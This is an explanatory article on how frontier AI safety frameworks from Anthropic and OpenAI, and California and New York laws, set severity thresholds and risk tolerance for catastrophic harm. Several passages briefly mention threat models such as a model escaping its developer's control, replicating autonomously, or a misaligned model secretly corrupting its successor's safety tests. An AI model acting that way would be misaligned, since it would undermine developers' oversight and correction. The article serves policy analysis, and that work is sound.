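# Severity thresholds and risk tolerance in frontier AI policies

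## Severity, probability and tolerance: the terms of a risk threshold

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. It describes the tests for these dangers and commits the developer to add safeguards, or to stop, when a model crosses a stated threshold.

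A severity threshold is the size of harm above which a policy or law treats a harm as severe, critical or catastrophic. Several frontier AI policies and several laws set this threshold as a number, ranging from more than 50 people killed or seriously injured to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. How likely such a harm may be before a developer has to stop is a separate question, which most policies address in words rather than numbers.

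### How the frameworks arose

The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR a primer on the concept. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time of that report were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a policy of this kind by December 2025.

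Much of that growth followed a promise made in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, each agreed to publish a framework naming the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they set those thresholds, to give examples of situations that would cross them, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

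That last promise is only as strict as the threshold it depends on, and the commitments let each company set that threshold almost entirely by itself. A signatory may base it on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or some mixture of these. The one firm condition is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached the threshold. A company can therefore keep the promise without giving a number for the harm or for its probability.

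To fill this gap, 27 countries and the EU announced at the same summit that they would define their own thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still found no standard quantitative definition of severe harm across developers.

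Legislators then began to write definitions into law. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As a result, a single company can now use more than one meaning of "catastrophic". OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, but it kept its older Preparedness Framework and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in what the company calls its plain meaning, for harms on the scale of existential threats, and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

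### Risk as a set of outcomes

Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave this definition to the 166 experts they surveyed for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Any real model, though, has a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability and severity.

An AI model might help someone release a pathogen. In an invented example, the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten people is one in 100, the chance of one that kills 1,000 is one in 10,000, and the chance of one that kills a million is one in 10 million. Multiplying each chance by its death toll gives 0.1 expected deaths a year in all three cases, so a ranking based only on that product would treat them as equal. Hardly anyone ranks them that way, because a city can recover from ten deaths in a way that it cannot from a million. This is a reason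 to consider the severity and probability of each outcome as well as the product.

A severity threshold divides the list at a single level of harm. A threshold of 1,000 deaths excludes the ten-death attack, although that attack is by far the most likely of the three. The threshold also puts the million-death attack in the same class as one that kills 1,000.

A severity threshold defines which outcomes count as catastrophic, but it does not forbid anything. Suppose two developers both declare that 1,000 deaths would be catastrophic. Their published definitions could match word for word even if one developer will accept a one in ten chance of such an event each year and the other a one in a million chance.

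| Tolerated chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one such event in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | about 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 0.001% |

The first and last rows have the same severity figure, but their expected deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Even a stated probability means little unless the policy also specifies the period and whose risk the limit covers. One in 10,000 per year is a different limit from one in 10,000 over the life of a model. If each of twelve developers keeps to one in 10,000 a year, and their risks are independent, the public faces a chance of roughly one in 830 a year.

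### Thresholds in compute, capability and risk

Policies and laws use several other kinds of line besides the severity threshold, and the pathogen case shows how little they have in common.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The New York law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can know it before training starts. But it doesn't measure what a model can do in biology, so a model below the threshold may be more useful to an attacker than one above it. Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement among their experts that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. Compute is better used as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

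A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further assessment or safeguards, whatever the measured probability of harm. For pathogens, the companies use much the same threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes it as the point at which a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. Developers test for it with question sets, probing by biologists, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. No single test is conclusive, and the word "significantly" leaves much to judgement, as the Forum concedes.

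A model can cross a capability threshold without putting anyone in danger, because a would-be attacker may also need a laboratory, materials and luck. The threshold also leaves out how many would-be attackers there are and how many victims they would claim. It therefore does not measure risk, although whoever sets it must have some view, perhaps unstated, of how much risk is too much.

(Usage varies here. Schuett and colleagues build adequate mitigations into their definition of a capability threshold, and reserve "red line" for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They note that neither definition has universal acceptance. Most company policies take the ability by itself as the threshold and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it.)

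A risk threshold combines a size of harm with a probability. For pathogens, it might allow no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses the model to cause a release that kills 1,000 or more people. This is the only type of threshold that directly addresses what people worry about, but it is hard to know whether a model exceeds it. There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate the probability, and Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range. If the estimate runs from one in 1,000 to one in a million, evaluators cannot tell whether the model is within a limit of one in 10,000. The Frontier Model Forum says capability thresholds became the most common type for biological risk because risk is so difficult to measure.

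The surveyed experts generally wanted several types of threshold used together, each for a different purpose. This finding should be treated with some caution because the questionnaire did not ask whether thresholds were a good tool and, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, may have implied that they were.

### Tolerance, and the risk it applies to

Any risk threshold is based on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer, a regulator or a society is prepared to accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that this tolerance should be expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a number only for the probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.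 They think regulators should set the figure through a democratic process, as aviation authorities do for aircraft.

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for its member companies, agrees that developers alone should not make the final decision about acceptable risk, but for now they still make it themselves. A company that releases a model with a given set of safeguards has accepted the remaining risk, and Campos and colleagues object that outsiders mostly cannot tell how large that risk is.

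Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and the Seoul signatories promised to keep it below their thresholds. Campos and colleagues describe how tolerance, capability and safeguards are related, so that any two determine the third. Suppose that a model able to coach a novice would, without safeguards, create a one in 100 chance a year of a release that kills 1,000 people. If the developer's tolerance is one in 10,000, the safeguards together have to prevent 99% of those releases. If a more capable successor doubles the risk without safeguards to one in 50, the safeguards have to prevent 99.5%. If nobody knows how to build safeguards that good, the developer has to hold back the model or admit to a higher tolerance.

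Before comparing a risk with a limit, a developer might deduct the effect of its safeguards, what people could already do without the model, or both. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Marginal risk is what the model adds to what other models and tools already allow, while absolute risk is the whole risk the model poses, with no deduction for those alternatives. The two deductions are independent, so a risk can be both residual and absolute. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are supposed to analyse the absolute risk that remains after the company's mitigations.

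Whether a limit applies to absolute or marginal risk can reverse a decision. Suppose that, with safeguards in place, the chance that an attacker uses the model in a release that kills 1,000 people is five in 10,000 a year, but that in four of those five cases the attacker would have done just as well with a rival's model. The absolute risk is five in 10,000 a year, and the marginal risk is one in 10,000. The model would exceed a limit of two in 10,000 on absolute risk but not on marginal risk.

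Anthropic argues for looking beyond its own absolute risk because the total risk is what matters to society. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The opposing concern is that small increases in risk accumulate, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each added one in 10,000 to the yearly risk, none would exceed a marginal limit of two in 10,000, but together they would add one in 1,000. Some developers guard against this by fixing the point of comparison at a past date. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. The Forum worries that fixed baselines may become too rigid as the world changes.

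### The jobs of a severity figure

A figure such as 1,000 deaths can serve four purposes in a policy or a law. In AI policies it mostly sets the scope of the document, while in American statutes it mostly supports duties to assess and report.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a clear example of using severity to define scope. The risks it covers include that of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. These figures help determine which dangers OpenAI will study, but they play no visible part in its decisions about whether to deploy a model. The test for deployment is whether residual risk stays within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins", and OpenAI attaches no probability to either phrase.

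A figure can also trigger a duty to assess or report. California's law requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the law's definition of that term determines what the developer has to look for. New York also defines the term by a figure. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but not every report depends on the figure. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes any death or bodily injury, as Bot Mutiny explains in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

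A third use would be to set liability. A statute could make a developer pay damages once its model had contributed to a harm above a certain size, which would give the developer a reason to prevent the harm as well as comply with procedures. California's legislators gave up liability provisions on the way to passing Senate Bill 53, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). New York's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are for breaches of the law's requirements. A developer that registered, published its framework and reported on time could in principle owe nothing under those provisions even if its model contributed to a disaster.

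Last, the figure can be paired with a probability to set a limit on acceptable risk. This is the only use that defines when a developer should stop, and it is also the rarest. Campos and colleagues compared the companies' policies with established practice in risk management and found no AI developer that explicitly set its tolerance in these terms.

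## The harm figures in developers' own policies

Two of the earliest frameworks, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), measured catastrophe in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a figure for human casualties, and in 2026 the company added a second, much lower threshold in a document for regulators. Anthropic has since dropped its figure and now describes catastrophe in words, using COVID-19 as a benchmark for one class of weapon.

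| Document | Term | Harm to people | Harm in money | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as an example | Directly caused by a model, and impossible without it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes existential risk |
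| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | "Plain meaning"; novel weapons "far beyond" COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 fatalities | $1 billion in property damages or losses | Single incident; material contribution by a model |
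| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | "Plain meaning"; novel weapons "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

### OpenAI's own threshold

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework (Beta), dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". It explicitly included existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

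Only the economic half of this definition included a number. Nobody outside the company could tell whether 60 deaths counted as "many". Either half was enough to meet the definition, so a low threshold for "many" would have made the dollar figure almost irrelevant, because few disasters cost hundreds of billions of dollars without also killing or badly hurting a large number of people.

OpenAI's definition of catastrophe also affected its decisions only indirectly. OpenAI used it to pick four areas to track: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each model from low to critical in each area. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. The ratings described models' abilities. For example, a model reached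 "high" on CBRN threats if its help would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat, however many people that threat might kill. OpenAI mentioned a death toll in its reasoning for the "critical" level, where it warned that a new pathogen of the most dangerous class could kill millions. It called all these levels speculative.

In the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", which it defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition no longer explicitly mentions existential risk, though any such risk would far exceed the new threshold. It now gives a rough number for human harm. "Thousands" presumably begins at about 2,000, and the count combines deaths and grave injuries, so an attack that killed 300 people and gravely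 injured 1,800 would qualify.

This definition has a larger role than the previous one. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it meets five criteria, which draw in part on Meta's framework. Severity is one of them. The capability must also be measurable and have a plausible path to the harm. Older tools must not be able to cause the harm in the same way, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that could cause severe enough harm can therefore still fail to qualify. OpenAI moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, to a separate list of research categories because its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature. OpenAI accepts that the risks on that list could also cause severe harm.

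In its description of autonomous replication, OpenAI refers to illegal activities that "collectively" amount to severe harm. Under its definition, harm can add up across many acts, even if no single act reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's rules on deployment and development also depend on the term "severe harm". A model reaches the High threshold when its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold when its capabilities create a qualitatively new route to severe harm, and OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them when it published the document.

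Under a literal reading of these rules, a model that made attacks killing 500 people much more likely, but larger attacks no more likely, would cross neither threshold, because 500 deaths is below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says that it set the bar high on purpose and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms, so the model would probably still have some safeguards. But the promises to delay deployment or halt development are part of the Preparedness Framework and concern severe harm.

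The literal reading may rarely matter in practice, because few abilities lead only to medium-sized disasters. Someone who can make a known pathogen might kill nobody, 500 people or many thousands, depending on the pathogen, the method of release and how quickly doctors notice. OpenAI's capability thresholds refer to the ability to make the weapon, so they cover all of these outcomes.

### The lower figure for regulators

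OpenAI's document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident that causes "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in "property damages or losses".

The California law behind these numbers also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's sentence leaves out. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. A chemical plant explosion that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths.

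This looks more like loose drafting than an attempt to narrow the duty. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", so it is an example of a covered risk, not the limit of what is covered. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI defines systemic risks as both catastrophic risks under the California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, so injuries are still included by reference. The sentence is nevertheless inaccurate as a summary of the law when quoted by itself.

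If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money than the one in its newer document. The Preparedness Framework also uses economic damage, which would naturally include output lost when a cyberattack stops factories or payments. The newer document uses property damages or losses, which may or may not include that lost output.

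Despite the large drop in its severity figure, OpenAI did not lower its capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The second of the three tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework uses the same test as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which is whether the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. The third tier repeats the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, too, the top tier is almost word for word the old Critical threshold.

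OpenAI can reasonably defend using the same capability test for 50 deaths and for thousands, since the same help to a novice could lead to 60 deaths or 6,000. But this also means that neither figure can have determined where OpenAI drew the line on capability, so the test must be based on something else, such as a judgement about which kinds of help are dangerous.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which has the lower threshold, also covers a wider range of dangers. It includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is neither a tracked category nor a research category in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. It also includes nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI had placed among its research categories. Coverage of these additions is limited so far. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than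 testing before it. On nuclear weapons, it says that much of the necessary information is classified and that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats.

### Anthropic's figure and its disappearance

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, described catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" and gave as an example "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". A footnote explains that the company had events of this magnitude in mind, but that the worst catastrophes could be far larger. The figures were therefore an approximate threshold for catastrophe.

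Anthropic also required that the devastation be "directly caused by an AI model" and that it would not have happened without the model. According to a footnote, "directly" excludes broad social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. The condition must still cover misuse, where a human attacker stands between the model and the victims, because Anthropic named deliberate misuse as the first of two sources of catastrophic risk.

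The second half of the condition is stricter than the test in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which requires only that a model contribute materially to the harm. If an attacker used a model to plan a release of nerve gas but could have planned it with textbooks, the model may have contributed materially. The attack still would not fit Anthropic's 2023 definition, because it would have happened without the model.

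Anthropic based its first system of safety levels on this idea of catastrophe, so a reader in 2023 could at least tell roughly how large a harm the company was trying to prevent. A model at the second level had no capabilities likely to cause a catastrophe. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it lacked the safety measures that a model's level required.

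In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But the introduction, capability thresholds and glossary give no figure for such harm, and the glossary's twelve terms include neither "catastrophic harm" nor "catastrophic risk". The changelog entries for versions 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 and 2.2 do not mention the definition of catastrophe.

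The thresholds for weapons in version 2.2 have no severity figure. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a private list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the list private, because it would show an attacker what to look for, but that reason doesn't apply to a severity figure such as a death toll.

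Anthropic completely rewrote the policy for version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and again defined catastrophic risk. It now uses the term in its plain meaning, for the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, and gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It declines to adopt any statutory definition. The wording is unchanged in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026.

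This bar appears much higher than the one Anthropic set in 2023. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have been a catastrophe under version 1.0. It might not qualify under version 3.4, because it would not threaten humanity's existence, and whether it destabilised global systems would depend on how governments reacted. The definition could still cover such an attack, since Anthropic gives examples rather than a limit, but those examples have moved from the lower end of the range of harm to the top.

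### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Anthropic's current policy includes one comparison with a real event, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic applied this threshold to models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, produce weapons whose potential damages were "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". In version 3.4, Anthropic refers instead to weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

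The new wording dates from May 2026. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company revised this threshold in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". None of the five changes the company lists for version 3.4 concerns weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the updated threshold.

The revision lowered the severity bar. A weapon that could cause another pandemic as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, fell outside the threshold in February and inside it by the summer. Anthropic also made the capability test more specific and probably harder to meet. Previously, a model only had to help attackers significantly. Now it has to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be a few hundred, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one. Because these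 changes have opposite effects, it's hard to say whether more models would now cross the threshold.

COVID-19 killed millions of people, so even the lower bar is about a thousand times higher than Anthropic's 2023 example. The comparison to COVID-19 has an advantage over "plain meaning" because people know roughly what COVID-19 did, but they might still disagree about whether "consequences" should include only deaths or also closed schools and lost income.

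The yardstick applies only to novel weapons. A separate threshold covers known weapons that a person with an undergraduate science degree might make with a model's help. For these, Anthropic refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" without giving a yardstick. The general definition in Anthropic's footnote is little help, because a known chemical agent in the hands of a small group could kill a great many people but could hardly destabilise the world. "Catastrophic" must therefore have a more modest meaning in this threshold than in the footnote, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more modest.

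For misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, Anthropic's concern is sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This harm is a rise in the probability of a disaster that may be years away, so it can't be measured by counting casualties at the time of the sabotage. For example, a model might secretly corrupt its successor's safety tests without hurting anyone that day.

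### One company, two definitions

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its Responsible Scaling Policy before it rewrote the policy. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the California law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would cover that law and other regulations. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the California law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that view differed from the law.

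OpenAI has the same arrangement, with the Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and the Preparedness Framework for its own use. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models according to the amount of computation used to train them, because the laws do. The Preparedness Framework has no such condition, so OpenAI could in principle apply it to a model trained with too little computation to fall under the laws.

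An attack that poisoned a city's water supply and killed 200 people would have a death toll well above the figure in California's law. If a model might help someone carry out such an attack, the developer must address that risk in its legal framework, provided the risk is foreseeable and material and fits one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. The same attack would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or as catastrophic in Anthropic's plain sense. Either company could therefore correctly report a catastrophic risk in its legal framework and none in its own policy.

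The two companies divide their decisions between the documents differently. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Under the Preparedness Framework, it will not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards are sufficient. A model covered by both has to pass both tests, so OpenAI must still consider disasters smaller than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of casualties if the model falls under the law. The Frontier Governance Framework also governs incident reports to the authorities, while the Preparedness Framework contains the commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold.

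Anthropic's voluntary policy governs the company's main assessments of its own risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, use the risk reports to decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The reports must explain whether benefits to the world justify the risks. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. How strict that promise is depends heavily on how it defines catastrophic risk, because containing threats to civilisation is a narrower task than containing every foreseeable way a model might contribute to 51 serious injuries.

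The two documents also cover different dangers. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, nuclear threats and radiological threats among the subjects of its compliance framework, but none of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy covers them. The policy does have a threshold for the automation of research, which is not on the framework's list.

Legislators control the statutory definition, while Anthropic's board can approve a change to the company's own after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the revisions did not concern severity, but the COVID-19 comparison shows how quickly a severity threshold can change.

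In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments define catastrophic risk in line with California's statute. It also outlined a possible system in which a government agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models, if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards. In that system, a definition that starts at about 50 casualties would help decide whether a company may release a model. Anthropic thus suggested a lower threshold for regulators than the one it uses for itself, with potentially heavier consequences.

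### Whether to publish a number

Anthropic says it keeps statutory figures out of its policy so that it can concentrate on the risks it considers most important and not expand the document to cover every legal obligation. This explains why it didn't adopt California's figure, but not why it has no figure of its own.

There are better arguments for leaving out a harm figure. Developers' tests measure whether a model can help with a task and don't estimate deaths. A policy with a threshold of 1,000 deaths might lead readers to think someone had estimated the toll, when employees had only judged that a certain ability was dangerous. OpenAI's unchanged capability thresholds are some evidence for this view, since two very different harm figures led to the same tests.

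Deaths and damage are also poor measures of some of the worst outcomes. If a model gained lasting control over a company's research, or a small group used AI to seize power, there might be few deaths and little damage at first. Judged by casualties, such events would be less severe than a train crash. Anthropic's phrase about the destabilisation of global systems at least covers them.

The main argument against leaving out a harm figure is that outsiders cannot check a promise about catastrophic risk without knowing how much harm counts as catastrophic. If Anthropic reported that catastrophic risk from its models was low, a reader would not know whether this covered an attack with 5,000 victims. Employees might not know either, and two of them could disagree about a model because they had different disasters in mind. Anthropic admits that its flexible approach to evidence has a related problem,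 because developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Developers may also have very different views of what counts as a catastrophe.

A company can also change what it means by an undefined word without changing the policy's text. Even a rough benchmark makes such a change easier to detect. Readers can see that Anthropic lowered its severity bar for novel weapons between versions 3.0 and 3.4 because both versions refer to COVID-19. If both had said only "catastrophic", readers could not have seen a change in how the company's staff understood the word.

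On balance, the case for including some figure seems stronger, mainly because doing so has so few drawbacks. The objection about false precision applies more to a sharp boundary, such as 50 or 1,000 deaths, than to an order of magnitude. A developer can also name harms it does not measure in deaths alongside those it does. Anthropic came close to this in 2023, when it gave thousands of deaths as an example and said that the worst cases could go far beyond that.

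## The harm figures in American bills and laws

California adopted its casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, late in the legislative process. A 2024 California bill used "mass casualties", and in July 2025 the bill that became the present law still set the figure at 100. New York's legislature also chose 100 and later replaced it with California's 50.

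The figure's legal effect weakened over the same period. The 2024 bill would have let the state take a model off the market because of the harm it might do. The laws California and New York eventually passed mostly require developers to describe such risks and report incidents.

| Text | Harm to people | Harm in money | What depends on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, June 2024 version | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Ban on release, shutdown orders, damages |
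| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Publication and reporting |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Publication and reporting |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Ban on deployment, publication and reporting |
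| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Publication and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, US House, July 2026 version | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Reporting, outside assessment, emergency orders, immunity for assessors |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Power to block a release |

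### SB 1047

In SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener proposed to regulate models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill's term for a disaster was "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
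- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether in one incident or several related ones
- the same amount of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony for a human
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Without a number for "mass casualties", a court would have had to decide whether 15 deaths were enough. The money figure did not apply to weapons, so if a radiological device made a business district unusable at a cost of $5 billion but hurt only a few people, the state would have had to argue that this was a grave harm of comparable severity.

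A developer could not release a model or use it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. The Attorney General could ask a court to have the model shut down or deleted and to award damages to victims, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which is $20 million and $60 million for a model that cost $200 million.

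The committee called a ban limited to such extreme cases the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The trade associations California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting but refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was objecting to the evidence behind the bill, so the objection would also have applied to a threshold of $5 billion.

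### A lower number in a narrower definition

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no ban on release. The July 2025 version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. By the time of the committee's September analysis, the casualty figure had dropped to 50.

Halving the number extended the definition to smaller disasters, but nearly every other change narrowed it. In July, the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while in September only a single incident counted. The July version covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In the September version, the model had to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, so a billion-dollar attack on a bank no longer counted if a criminal directed the model step by step. The legislators also replaced a broad reference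 to serious or violent felonies with murder and assault, and kept extortion and theft.

The definition therefore became broader for a single release of a pathogen made with a model's expert help, but narrower for a series of cyberattacks under human direction. The lower casualty figure makes no difference in the cyberattack case.

According to the committee, the narrowing was a response to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted more amendments. The concessions included dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Since the change to the casualty figure broadened the bill, the figure's level was probably not the opponents' main worry. Supporters included Anthropic and the bill's three sponsors, Encode Justice,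 Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

### The California definition, clause by clause

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Under the enacted definition, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, a risk must meet several conditions to count as catastrophic.

The risk must first be "foreseeable and material". The statute doesn't define either term, and it doesn't give a probability, as a numerical limit on risk would, or a time period. Lawyers usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a reasonable person in the same position could anticipate, so a developer could not exclude a risk simply by failing to look for it. "Material" presumably rules out remote possibilities, but one company might set the cutoff at one in 100 a year and another at one in 100,000.

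The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before any customer has used it, for example if thieves could copy it or the company's own staff rely on it.

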